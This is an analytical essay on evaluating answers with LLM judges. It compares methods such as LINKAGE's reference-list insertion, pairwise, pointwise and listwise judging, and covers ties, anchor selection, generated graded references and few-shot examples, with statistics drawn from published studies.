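| Reference 4 | "My phone has both." |
| New answer | "Use Bluetooth to pair a headset with your phone and Wi-Fi to get the phone online." |

A sensible judge would reply 2, because the headset answer explains less than Reference 1 but is more useful than Reference 2. The answer doesn't mention a local network, but that matters only if it makes the answer worse than one of its neighbors in the list.

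The swapped answer, which has the two technologies the wrong way round, is harder to place. It should go near the bottom, but the list doesn't show whether a false answer is worse than a useless one like Reference 4. *LINKAGE* argues that references of different styles and quality let a judge pick up an unwritten standard that a single correct answer can't convey. But the judge could infer the wrong standard. In this list the best reference is the longest and the worst is the shortest, so a judge might conclude that longer answers are better.

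The worked case in *LINKAGE* uses the same question, with its own four references and two candidates. People had graded one candidate 0 and the other 2. The judge ranked the candidate graded 0 fifth, below every reference, and the candidate graded 2 first, above the best reference. Reversing the scale turns these ranks into scores of 1 and 5.

The judge put the two answers in the right order, so any rank correlation for this pair would be perfect. But it gave the second answer the top place, even though people had not given that answer the top grade of 3. This mistake would matter if a better answer were added, because the better answer could at most tie with it. It would also matter to anyone who used the place as a grade rather than to sort answers.

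### Two other ways to use the same list

A pointwise judge can receive the same references and still grade the candidate on a fixed scale, using the references as examples of good and bad answers. In LINKAGE, the reply is the candidate's place among the references, so in principle the judge has to compare the candidate with them. Since both prompts contain the same texts and both replies are a single number, it's hard to tell from the replies how differently the model treats the two prompts.

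The other alternative is to compare the candidate with each reference in a separate pairwise judgment and combine the verdicts in a weighted sum. Consistent verdicts contain the same information as the candidate's place in the list, which is one more than the number of references that beat it. The headset answer loses to Reference 1 and beats the other three, so it comes second.

Separate verdicts can conflict, however. A judge might prefer the headset answer to Reference 1 but prefer Reference 2 to the headset answer, and no place in the list fits both verdicts. A weighted sum still turns them into a score, while LINKAGE requires the judge to choose one place. But one wrong reply in LINKAGE can move a candidate from the top of the list to the bottom, whereas one wrong pairwise verdict changes the count of wins by only one.

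Comparisons with a fixed answer are also less reliable when the judge favors an answer because of its position. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges each compare 500 candidates with a fixed answer in both orders. On a scale from −2 to 2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B leaned toward the second answer by 0.33, and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B leaned toward the first by 0.89. When Nemotron compared an answer with itself, it declared a tie only 42.3% of the time.

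A bias that large can outweigh the judge's real preference. If the candidate always comes first, Nemotron will tend to rank both good and bad candidates above the anchor, so the comparison will hardly distinguish between them. Running each comparison in both orders helps but doubles the number of calls. Inserting a candidate into a list avoids this particular problem, though a judge could still favor certain positions in the list.

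### What the original tests found

The experiments in *LINKAGE* used two judges, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, and three sets of non-factoid questions:

- ANTIQUE (500 questions), which people originally asked on Yahoo! Answers and for which crowd workers graded the answers on four levels;
- TREC-DL-NF (55), the non-factoid questions from a long-running evaluation of search methods;
- WebGLM (50), for which a single annotator judged the answers.

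On TREC-DL-NF, Mistral-7B's Spearman correlation with the human grades was 0.297 when it compared each candidate with the references in pairs, 0.338 when it scored each candidate with the list in the prompt, and 0.354 with LINKAGE. All of these are zero-shot results. (The paper also combines the method with few-shot examples, which a later section covers.)

The comparison between 0.338 and 0.354 is the most informative because the judge sees the same references both times and only the task differs. Asking for a place instead of a grade added 0.016, which is very little for 55 questions. If the advantage varied between questions with a standard deviation of only 0.1, chance alone would produce an average difference at least that large in about one test in four. The 0.057 lead over pairwise comparison is more convincing. Probably, the form of the reply made little difference to Mistral-7B once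 it had the list, but splitting the list into separate comparisons made its judgments worse.

All three correlations are also low, so a user who needs to trust the ranking of answers to a single question would gain little from choosing the best of the three.

On WebGLM, LINKAGE identified the best answer for 76% of the questions, but it identified both the best and the worst answers for only 34%. BLEU, which only counts shared words, identified both for 44%.

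With 50 questions, those percentages amount to 38, 17 and 22 questions. LINKAGE picked the best answer but missed the worst on 21 questions. It got both right on five fewer questions than BLEU, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if BLEU had succeeded on every question where LINKAGE did and on exactly five others, a two-sided sign test would give a *p*-value of 0.06. LINKAGE's failure to identify the worst answer is harder to dismiss. It may have given several weak answers the same low rank, which would leave no way to tell which was worst.

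### Four references, five places

With four references, the candidates share five places. A question can easily have 100 candidates in tests of search engines. If the judge spreads them evenly, each place holds 20, and 950 of the 4,950 pairs tie, or 19%. An even spread gives the fewest possible ties. If 50 candidates are worse than the worst reference and the other places hold 20, 15, 10 and 5, 32% of the pairs tie.

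With many candidates, *K* references can separate at most about *K*/(*K* + 1) of the pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that a single anchor with win-or-lose verdicts separates at most half. Four references raise the limit to 80%, nine to 90% and nineteen to 95%. Each further gain requires a much longer list, which the judge has to read in full for every candidate.

Even with five places for four grades, the judge's ties differ from the ties in the human grades, because the references sit in the middle of the grades instead of at the boundaries between them. Suppose that the list has one reference for each grade from 3 down to 0, that each grade has equally many candidates, and that half of the candidates with a given grade are slightly better than its reference and half slightly worse. A judge that never makes a mistake will put half of the 3s in first place, the other half in second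 place with half of the 2s, and so on down the list.

With many candidates, this faultless judge has a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the human grades and a tau-b of 0.86. Its pairwise accuracy is only 0.78 when ties must match. Ties therefore limit how well LINKAGE can score, but unless the candidates' grades were very uneven, most of the shortfall behind Mistral-7B's correlation of 0.354 must come from putting answers in the wrong place.

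Gondara and colleagues show how judges use a short scale in practice. They had the same three judges score 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in several formats, and they compared the scores with earlier scores from GPT-4, not with human ratings. Three of the formats scored one answer at a time:

| Format | Pairs with the same score | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top-scored answer was also GPT-4's top answer |
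|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 40–47% | 54–62% |

The ranges cover the three judges. Picking an answer at random would match GPT-4's top choice 36% of the time. Ties were common even though each prompt had fewer than four answers on average, and their number depended almost entirely on the format rather than the judge. If that also holds for places in a list, a stronger judge won't remove LINKAGE's ties.

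When scoring from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, mostly multiples of five, and produced as many ties as a scale with 7 to 10 evenly used levels would. A reference list would need at least six to nine references to produce as few ties. Ties were a worse problem in Landesberg's results, where GPT-5's scores from 0 to 100 left answers tied for the top in 99% of prompts.

Tau-b can hide the agreement lost with a coarse scale, because its correction for ties offsets part of the loss. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, tau-b was higher for accept-or-reject verdicts (0.548) than for scores from 0 to 100 (0.515), even though the finer scores picked GPT-4's top-ranked answer more often (60.7% of the time against 50.5%). Anyone who uses LINKAGE to pick the best answer should also report tau-a or the share of correct top choices.

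Ties matter less when the aim is to select a large batch of good answers. Gondara and colleagues trained models on answers selected with each format and found no reliable difference, although their experiment could have missed a small one.

### Breaking the ties

One remedy for ties is a longer list. Another is to have the judge place the candidates first and then rank those that share a place against each other. *RankBuffer* (2026) does this to produce rewards for training a model on open-ended tasks. The list initially contains four earlier answers to the same question, which serve as the references, though the paper calls them anchors. The judge, Qwen3-30B, inserts eight new answers one at a time. It then sees any answers that share a place together and ranks them. Answers in different places keep their order from the list.

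For example, suppose five candidates, A to E, land in places 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4. The judge needs one more call to rank B, C and D. If it puts them in the order C, D, B, the full ranking is A, C, D, B, E.

The second step adds few calls. Over four passes through 1,000 questions, *RankBuffer* used about 36,900 judge calls, or 9.2 for each set of eight answers. Eight of those calls insert the answers, and the other 1.2 rank answers that share a place, so an average of 1.2 places per question held more than one answer. If the answers had been spread randomly over the available places, more than two places would have been shared. The most likely explanation is that the eight answers, which all came from one model and were probably of similar quality, tended to land in the same place. When that happens, insertion determines only part of the order, and the judge has to rank the remaining answers directly.

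A judge can often tell apart two answers that it scored equally. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 declared another tie on such pairs only 2.1% of the time.

Models trained with RankBuffer's rewards scored an average of 3.8 points higher across four benchmarks than models trained with the best rewards from one-at-a-time scoring. The same Qwen model judged both the training and the benchmarks, so the higher scores are evidence that the trained models suited that judge, but they don't measure its agreement with people.

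Token probabilities can break ties without a second step. The judge assigns a probability to each place it could give a candidate, and the average place, weighted by those probabilities, is rarely the same for two candidates. If the judge gives place 2 a probability of 60% and place 3 a probability of 40%, the score is 2.4. A candidate with 90% on place 2 and 10% on place 3 scores 2.1 and ranks higher, although the judge's most probable reply is "2" for both. Gondara and colleagues note that such weighting would make a coarse scale effectively continuous. It requires access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers, and a separate test would be needed to check whether the extra detail matches human preferences.

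### Ranking all the candidates together

LINKAGE's judge never sees two candidates at once. Plain listwise judging, where it sees them all together, is the opposite approach. *MinosEval* (2025) compared the two with GPT-4 as the judge, on sets of questions and answers built from AlignBench, a benchmark of Chinese-language requests, and GaokaoBench, which draws on the Chinese college entrance exam. These are the Spearman correlations with the human rankings, multiplied by 100:

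| Method | AlignBench | GaokaoBench |
|---|---|---|
| LINKAGE | 43.8 | 44.6 |
| Plain listwise ranking | 51.5 | 64.7 |

Plain listwise ranking won by about 8 points on one set and 20 on the other. Both methods gave the judge a reference answer, so this result doesn't measure the effect of having one. Plain listwise ranking also let the judge compare the candidates with each other.

Ties probably explain part of the gap. A complete order has no ties, but LINKAGE gives first place to every candidate that beats the best reference. Suppose people rank five answers from 1 to 5. If LINKAGE puts the best three in first place, the fourth in second and the last in third, its Spearman correlation is 0.89, even though it reverses no pair. If the best four share first place, the correlation is 0.71, and if all five tie, it can't be calculated. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how the evaluation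 breaks ties and how it handles questions where every candidate ties.

GPT-4o wrote some of the candidate answers and also proposed rankings, which people then corrected to produce the human rankings. People changed 98.39% of its rankings, so they didn't just approve them. But swapping two neighboring answers counts as a change, so the figure doesn't measure how much of GPT-4o's order survived. Because GPT-4o proposed rankings of the candidates, any remaining influence might favor a related model that also ranks them together over one that places each answer separately. That could inflate the lead of plain listwise ranking, though it seems unlikely to account for 20 points.

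References of different quality can still help a judge that ranks everything together. *MinosEval* sorts questions into factoid and non-factoid and treats them differently. For factoid questions, the judge checks each answer for key points. For non-factoid ones, a model first writes example answers at five quality levels, and the judge uses them while it ranks the candidates. On the non-factoid questions in ANTIQUE, the examples raised agreement from 68.5 to 75.9. (How such generated lists compare with lists of real answers is a matter for the next section.)

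LINKAGE seems to help the judge by showing it what good, middling and bad answers look like, but to hurt it by hiding the other candidates, at least when they would all fit comfortably in one prompt. This would explain both results. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer judge might place single answers more accurately, but it would still have only five positions to choose from.

In plain listwise ranking, the order of the candidates in the prompt can affect the result, a problem that LINKAGE avoids. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), a benchmark of mobile apps written by models, addresses this by having the judge rank each set three times in shuffled order and combining the results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Kendall's tau with human rankings was 0.716, and the judge and the humans agreed on the best candidate 83.6% of the time. Those candidates were app screens, so the figures don't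 carry over directly to written answers. A smaller trial for the same benchmark compared listwise, pairwise and pointwise judging. The three methods agreed on the best and worst candidates but disagreed on those in the middle, where pointwise scores also tied in every case tested.

### How many judge calls does each method need?

The number of calls depends on the number of candidates, *n*, and for some methods on the number of references, *K*. The last column gives the number of answers the judge must read, including references, which is a better guide to the price than the number of calls when the answers are long. The examples use four references, except for plain listwise ranking, which uses one, and pointwise scoring without references, which uses none.

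| Method | Judge calls | 8 candidates | 100 candidates | Answers read for 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain listwise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Pointwise, no references | *n* | 8 | 100 | 8 |
| Pointwise, list in the prompt | *n* | 8 | 100 | 40 |
| LINKAGE | *n* | 8 | 100 | 40 |
| List, then ranking within shared places | *n* + number of shared places | 9–12 | 101–105 | 44–48 |
| Pairwise against each reference | *nK* | 32 | 400 | 64 |
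| Pairwise, every pair of candidates | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 28 | 4,950 | 56 |

Running each pairwise comparison in both orders doubles the pairwise figures, and running a listwise prompt in three shuffled orders triples the figures in the first row. In the trial for *Looks Right, Works Right*, ranking five candidates in three shuffled orders took 3 calls per task, while comparing every pair in both orders took 20.

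Listwise judging makes fewer calls, but the price doesn't fall in proportion because each call contains all the answers. *SEAL* (2026), which studies how to rank models on benchmarks that have become too easy, estimated the cost of judging eight candidates per task on the programming benchmark HumanEval. At prices typical of GPT-5, listwise judging cost $6.74, pointwise judging $17.10 and comparing every pair $173.79. Listwise judging used an eighth as many calls as pointwise judging but cost about 40% as much. LINKAGE should cost more than pointwise judging and less than comparing every pair, since it makes as many calls as pointwise judging but with a longer prompt each time. Some providers charge less for text that repeats from one prompt to the next, which could reduce LINKAGE's cost because its list of references can come first and stay the same for every candidate.

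For a small, fixed set of candidates, plain listwise ranking takes less compute than LINKAGE and, based on the evidence from GPT-4, agrees more closely with human rankings. LINKAGE makes more sense when the candidates don't fit into one prompt or when new ones keep arriving, because it can place each new answer on the same scale as the old ones with one call. Listwise ranking would have to rank all the answers again.

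## Which mix of quality levels works best?

References separate candidates best when they are about as good as the candidates. If nearly every candidate beats a reference, or nearly every candidate loses to it, the comparison does little to help the judge rank them. When nobody knows how good the candidates will be, the safest mix is an even spread of references from good to bad, though few experiments have tested this directly. A model can also write these references of varying quality, and such references have helped a judge that ranks all the candidates together.

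### A reference has to fall between two candidates

A reference separates two candidates only if one is better than it and the other is worse. Let *p* be the share of candidates that beat the reference. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of the verdict is *p*(1 − *p*). The reference separates two randomly picked candidates with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Candidates that beat the reference | Variance of the verdict | Pairs separated |
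|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 32% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 10% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a gold reference that 5% of candidates beat separates as few pairs as a terrible answer that 95% beat. A gold reference can still help by giving the judge knowledge, which the formula doesn't account for.

In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) arrive at the same expression by asking which two texts a judge should compare next when comparing every pair is impractical. In one version of their method, the best choice is the pair with the highest value of *p*(1 − *p*) multiplied by the remaining uncertainty about the gap in quality between the two texts. Here *p* is the predicted probability that the judge will prefer the first text. The rule therefore favors texts of similar quality, unless earlier comparisons have already established how far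 apart they are.

Several references divide the candidates into groups, and the share of pairs they separate is 1 minus the sum of the squared group sizes, where each size is a fraction of all candidates. That share is highest when the groups are equal, so four references should be at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles of the candidates, whatever their grades.

Suppose that people grade answers from 3 to 0, that the references are evenly spaced within their grades, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Here is how two lists of four references compare:

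| Candidates | List with grades 3, 2, 1, 0 | List with grades 3, 3, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% in each grade | 78% of pairs separated | 56% |
| 70% with grade 3, 20% with grade 2, 10% with grade 1 | 65% | 79% |

Each list does better on one set of candidates. The even list is safer because it separates 65% of pairs on its worse set, while the other list separates only 56% on its own worse set. But the second row is probably closer to how people use LLM judges now, since current models rarely write useless answers. Anyone with a few dozen candidates could have people rank them once, then use the answers at the right percentiles as references for judging later candidates.

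### Even lists and longer lists

*LINKAGE* varied the length and mix of grades in the reference list while keeping the candidates the same. It reports that an even spread of grades always gave the best results on both ANTIQUE and TREC-DL-NF. It attributes this to an even list showing the judge every grade without biasing it toward any.

Better separation can't account for a large advantage. Take three lists of eight references and candidates spread evenly over the four grades:

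| Grades in the list | Pairs separated by a faultless judge |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 88% |
| 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 87% |
| 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 84% |

With eight references, even a lopsided list includes every grade, so the differences between mixes are small. If balanced lists do much better in practice, either they give the judge a better idea of the grading standard, as *LINKAGE* suggests, or the candidates happened to suit them.

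"Always" is also a strong word for two datasets, one of which has only 55 questions. *MinosEval* shows how much results on these datasets can change with the sample. It drew five samples from each, with two to four candidates per question, and had GPT-4 judge them. These are the average Spearman correlations, with the standard deviation between samples in brackets:

| Method | ANTIQUE | TREC-DL-NF |
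|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 0.560 (0.015) | 0.603 (0.028) |
| LINKAGE | 0.577 (0.017) | 0.723 (0.024) |
| Plain listwise ranking | 0.686 (0.032) | 0.730 (0.034) |

LINKAGE varied about as much as pointwise scoring, and both varied less than plain listwise ranking. On TREC-DL-NF, a different sample could easily move the score of any of the three by 0.02 or 0.03. The test of different mixes kept the candidates fixed, which removes some of this variation. But the results still depend on which answers happen to represent each grade, so a small difference between two mixes means little without several draws of each.

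*LINKAGE* found that longer reference lists helped on ANTIQUE but hurt on TREC-DL-NF. It attributes the gain to the noise in ANTIQUE's web data, because more references help the judge work out the criteria. It argues that on TREC-DL-NF, which is cleaner, the extra text mainly made the prompt harder to understand.

This partly fits the arithmetic. A longer list separates more pairs, so it should help any judge that can use it. If agreement falls instead, the judge must be placing answers less accurately. Shi and colleagues similarly found that their judges did worse with three good references in the prompt than with one. However, the datasets differ in more than noise, and *LINKAGE* used Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Current models handle long prompts much better, so they may be able to use lists that were too long for those two.

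### When the grades themselves are unreliable

A list that looks evenly spread may not be, if the grades behind it are mostly noise. Yeadon and colleagues ran into this problem with physics essays. They had 60 scripts of five short essays each, and five people marked every script out of 100. The scripts at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the average mark went into the prompt with their marks, and five LLM judges then marked the other 55. (Strictly, such scripts are references only where the essays answer the same question.)

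The judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. These are the results for the average of their marks:

| The prompt contains | Average error in marks | Spearman correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| The essays only | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Marking guidance | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Marking guidance and five marked scripts | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The marked scripts cut the judges' error by three quarters but did not improve their ranking. The judges had marked about 14 points too low on average without them, but now gave nearly every script a mark in the sixties, and their marks varied even less than the human ones. The resulting error of 3.2 is smaller than the typical difference between two human markers, 6.8, but a judge can achieve that by giving every script a mark close to the average.

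This result is weak evidence on whether a wide spread of references can improve a ranking, because the human markers hardly agreed on how to rank the scripts. The average correlation between two markers was only 0.054. Yeadon and colleagues report how consistent a single marker is, and the standard formula for averaging raters then implies that only about 15% of the variation in the five-person averages reflects consistent differences between scripts. The script at the 95th percentile may have been there mostly by luck, in which case the judges saw five scripts of similar quality with different marks.

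Before building a reference list from graded answers, it is worth checking that two people would put those answers in the same order. If they wouldn't, a list with fewer quality levels and larger gaps between them is probably better.

### Graded answers written by a model

Most questions don't come with a set of graded answers. They may come with only one good answer, or none. For these questions, *LINKAGE* proposes having an LLM write the whole set, from good to bad.

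*MinosEval* does this for non-factoid questions, starting from one reference answer:

1. A model receives the question and the reference, and writes five answers, labelled excellent, good, fair, poor and bad.
2. The judge receives the question, the reference, the five labelled answers and all the candidates.
3. The judge ranks the candidates from best to worst.

Nobody edits the five answers. The prompt for writing them lists four criteria (factual accuracy, logic, conciseness and clarity) but doesn't specify how a poor answer should fail. For "What is wifi vs bluetooth?", the model could write a poor answer by mixing up the two technologies, being vague or rambling. Each would give the judge a different idea of what counts as poor.

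These are the Spearman correlations with human rankings, multiplied by 100, for the non-factoid questions in the two Chinese datasets. GPT-4 is the judge, and each question has six candidates.

| Method | AlignBench | GaokaoBench |
|---|---|---|
| LINKAGE, placing one candidate at a time | 48.3 | 52.0 |
| Ranking all candidates together, without graded answers | 53.4 | 76.7 |
| Ranking all candidates together, with graded answers | 60.1 | 81.2 |

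The graded answers raised the correlation by about seven points on AlignBench and five on GaokaoBench, similar to the seven on ANTIQUE. They also made the results on ANTIQUE steadier, reducing the standard deviation across its five samples from 0.031 to 0.008.

LINKAGE did much worse, although it also had a list of five references at different quality levels. A model probably wrote these too, since the datasets supply only one reference per question. The candidates came from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and four smaller but competent models, and most of their answers would be better than one a model had made bad on purpose. The two lowest references may therefore have separated hardly any candidates, leaving about four useful positions for six answers, which could explain the poor result. A judge that ranks the candidates together doesn't need references that fall between them, and it can still use the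 bad examples to learn which faults matter.

The graded answers seem to have lowered the correlation with human rankings on factoid questions. When *MinosEval* used them for every question in AlignBench, the overall correlation was 54.0, compared with 51.5 for plain listwise ranking. But the correlation on the 384 non-factoid questions was 60.1, which implies about 46 on the 299 factoid questions, where plain ranking reached 49.0. Perhaps the judge needed only the correct answer for factoid questions, and the four weaker versions were a distraction.

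A list written by one model in one go has two likely advantages over a list of real answers. The model can make each answer clearly worse than the one before, while adjacent answers in a human-graded list may be nearly equal or in the wrong order. The answers also share a style, so the judge is less likely to mistake a difference in style for a difference in quality. But real answers often fail in different ways from invented ones, for instance by being fluent and detailed but wrong.

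In generated lists, quality can also correlate with length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a benchmark whose outputs were generated at preset quality levels, the better outputs strongly tend to be longer. The paper notes that this may be inherent, since a more thorough answer usually takes more words.

In *MinosEval*, the list doesn't seem to have made the judge prefer long answers. For the non-factoid questions in AlignBench, the answers that people ranked first were on average 39% longer than the ones they ranked last, compared with 30% in the judge's rankings. But in a review of 200 errors, *MinosEval* lists low-quality generated answers as one of five causes, so it makes sense to read a sample of the generated answers before using them.

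### Comparing with better answers or with worse ones

In *Crowd Comparative Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), models of very different strength, from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B to Mistral Nemo, write extra answers to the question. The judge compares each of the two candidate answers with each extra answer and writes down its reasons. It then chooses between the candidates with a selection of these comparisons in its prompt.

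The selection can include comparisons that the candidate lost, comparisons that it won, or both. With GPT-4o as the judge and 16 comparisons in the prompt, these were the average accuracies over five benchmarks of answer pairs:

| Comparisons in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Only those that the candidate won | 76.5% |
| Equal numbers of wins and losses | 78.1% |
| A random selection | 78.6% |
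| Only those that the candidate lost | 79.2% |
| Only those that the candidate lost, with the verdicts removed | 80.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that losses are more useful because the judge explains in detail what is wrong with a losing answer, but may say little about a winning one beyond that it is correct. The evidence against using only wins is fairly good, since using only wins was also the worst option with eight comparisons. The evidence for using only losses is weaker. The paper's text ranks the equal mix second, but in its results a random selection did half a point better. Both contain wins and losses, so a gap of that size may well be noise, and using only losses beat the random selection by only 0.6 points.

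Removing the verdicts improved accuracy, so the benefit comes mainly from the written criticism rather than from knowing whether the candidate won. The *p*(1 − *p*) rule doesn't account for this criticism, because it counts each comparison only as a win or loss. For a judge that writes out its reasons, references slightly better than the candidates could be more useful than the rule implies.

Part of the gain comes from the extra computation. When GPT-4o judged each pair 16 times without any extra answers and combined the judgments, it reached 76.9%. On the human votes from MT-Bench, the best selection scored 83.6%, only one point more than combining repeated judgments did on the same votes. Its advantage was much larger on a benchmark designed to expose judges' biases, where it scored 85.0%, compared with 77.9% for combining repeated judgments and 68.5% without any help.

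The experiment leaves open which writers' answers help most. Zhang and colleagues mixed weak and strong writers but didn't compare them.

### A middling anchor for ranking whole models

The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks that compare every model with one anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of 22 models as the anchor on Arena-Hard v2.0 and found that the best and worst models make poor anchors, although they are commonly used. A poor anchor greatly reduced the correlation with human rankings, and the choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

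As the paper's title suggests, a mediocre model works better as the anchor. If the strongest model is the anchor, most other models lose most of their comparisons, so the benchmark hardly separates them. The weakest model causes the same problem because most other models win most of their comparisons against it.

They also calculated how many questions such a benchmark needs, and concluded that standard benchmarks are too small to distinguish competitive models reliably. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose one model beats a middling anchor on 50% of questions and a slightly better model beats it on 55%. If the verdicts are independent and there are no ties, a benchmark needs about 1,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, but Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750.

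If the anchor is instead a weak model that the first model beats on 95% of questions, the better model should beat it on about 95.9%. This assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength, as in the widely used Bradley-Terry model. The gap shrinks from five points to less than one, and detecting it takes about 9,000 questions. The verdicts also vary less, but that only partly makes up for the smaller gap.

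Rankings of models can change with the anchor even when none of the anchors is extreme. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used each of 20 models in turn as the anchor on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. When the rankings were compared two at a time, an average of 61% of the models had the same place in both.

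Their results also give a reason not to choose an anchor too close to the candidates in quality. They looked for cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 Turbo produced cycles on 4% of questions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8% when they were similar. A close anchor therefore gives more information per verdict but also leads to more of these contradictions, which make comparisons through an anchor unreliable.

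The extra information seems worth it for a judge like GPT-4 Turbo, whose verdicts were far from random even when the models were similar. Random verdicts would produce cycles 25% of the time. GPT-3.5 came close to that rate, with cycles on 21% to 23% of questions whether or not the models were similar, and no choice of anchor is likely to make such a judge reliable.

Comparing every model with every other, instead of with a single anchor, improved agreement somewhat. When Xu and colleagues did this, Kendall's tau with the Chatbot Arena ranking rose from 0.821 to 0.863 with a correction for answer length, and from 0.632 to 0.684 without it. The correction made a much bigger difference than the change of method.

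Comparing every pair of models takes many judgments, so they also tested a tournament in which each new model meets opponents close to its estimated strength. Each new model needs about log₂ *M* opponents on a leaderboard of *M* models, or five instead of 19 on a leaderboard of 20. The resulting rankings agreed with human rankings almost as well as those from the full set of comparisons.

### From whole models to single answers

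The results for anchors don't carry over directly to ranking the answers to one question. To rank models, the judge compares each model's answers with the anchor's on hundreds of questions, so the average win rate can take hundreds of values and a single anchor can produce a fine-grained ranking. When the judge ranks the answers to one question, it compares each with the anchor only once, so many of them end up tied.

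A middling model may also answer an easy question as well as any other model and get a hard one completely wrong. These differences average out over a whole benchmark, but for a single question, the reference has to be middling among the answers to that question. Someone who wants to rank single answers should therefore choose a reference for each question based on the quality of the text rather than the model's reputation.

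The idea behind the tournament is easier to transfer. A judge can compare a candidate with the middle reference in a sorted list, then with the middle reference of the better or worse half, and so on. With seven references, three comparisons are enough to place the candidate in one of eight positions, and the later comparisons are always with references close to it. But one wrong verdict at the start sends the candidate to the wrong half, so the first comparison is most worth running in both orders.

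## Do few-shot examples bring the judge closer to people than zero-shot prompting?

Few-shot examples help some judges a lot, but they don't reliably increase a judge's agreement with people. In one of the clearest gains, Mistral-7B agreed much better with human grades after seeing a single example of an unusual judging task. When three larger judges graded 29 tasks of a more ordinary kind, examples lowered agreement about as often as they raised it. Examples more dependably make a judge's verdicts consistent, but consistent verdicts can still differ from people's.

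### What an example can teach

An example can show a judge the output format, how to read the scale, and which qualities people reward.

Few-shot examples can raise measured agreement by showing the judge how to format its verdict. If the prompt asks for "A" or "B" and the judge writes a paragraph without choosing either, the software collecting the verdicts has to drop the case or count it as an error. An example that ends in "Better answer: B" can prevent this, so more verdicts are readable. If the judge already follows the format, the examples only make its wording more consistent.

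Misreading the scale can do more damage. *LINKAGE* ranks the best answer number 1, whereas most scales give good answers high numbers. A judge that sometimes reverses the scale will rank good answers at the bottom, and one example may be enough to prevent this. Examples can also show how strict to be. If people give a correct but thin answer a 2, a judge shown such a case may stop giving similar answers a 3. That improves exact matches with human grades, but not necessarily the ranking.

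When the judge already understands the task, few-shot examples can improve its ranking only by teaching it which qualities people reward. In the example from the first section, "Both are germs" loses to an answer that explains how a virus differs from a bacterium. A judge could infer that people want a real difference, and apply this when judging answers about Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. But the example helps only if its verdict matches what people think and the judge didn't already share that preference.

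Capable judges often already share the standard people apply. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) points out that most judging tasks reward qualities that models learn to favor in training. Examples should therefore help most when people apply an unusual standard, though the paper says evidence is mixed on how well models use information in their prompts.

### GPT-4 became more consistent but no closer to people

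In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried few-shot examples to reduce position bias. GPT-3.5 wrote two answers to each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench, and three judges compared the answers in both orders. The few-shot prompt contained three examples: a win for the first answer, a win for the second, and a tie.

| Judge | Prompt | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
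|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Zero-shot | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | Few-shot | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Zero-shot | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Few-shot | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | Few-shot | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

All three judges became more consistent, but GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench stayed about the same.

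Examples can make GPT-4 more consistent without changing its final verdict. A verdict that changes with the order of the two answers already counts as a tie, and it remains a tie if the examples lead GPT-4 to declare one in both orders. That may have happened often here, because one model wrote both answers in each pair and one of the three examples was a tie.

GPT-4 also wrote the verdicts in the examples, so they could show the model how it usually judges, but they contained no new information about what people prefer.

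The examples partly replaced GPT-3.5's bias toward the first answer with a bias toward the second. The longer prompts also made each judgment four times as expensive, and Zheng and colleagues kept the zero-shot prompt for their main results.

### One example was enough for Mistral-7B

*LINKAGE* measured the effect on agreement directly. Mistral-7B placed each candidate in a sorted reference list, with up to five examples in the prompt. These are its Spearman correlations with the human grades:

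| Examples | TREC-DL-NF | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.310 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.401 |
| 5 | 0.473 | 0.393 |

The first example produced more than 90% of the largest gain on TREC-DL-NF and all of it on ANTIQUE. This suggests that Mistral-7B mainly learned how the task works, since a single example can show that the reply should be a rank and that a low number means a good answer. If the judge had been learning people's preferences, the second and third examples should have helped more.

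*LINKAGE* attributes the decline after the first example to longer prompts. This would fit the difference between the datasets, since each reference list has eight answers on ANTIQUE and four on TREC-DL-NF. If every example includes a full list, a prompt with five examples contains six lists, counting the one for the question being judged. That makes 48 references on ANTIQUE and 24 on TREC-DL-NF.

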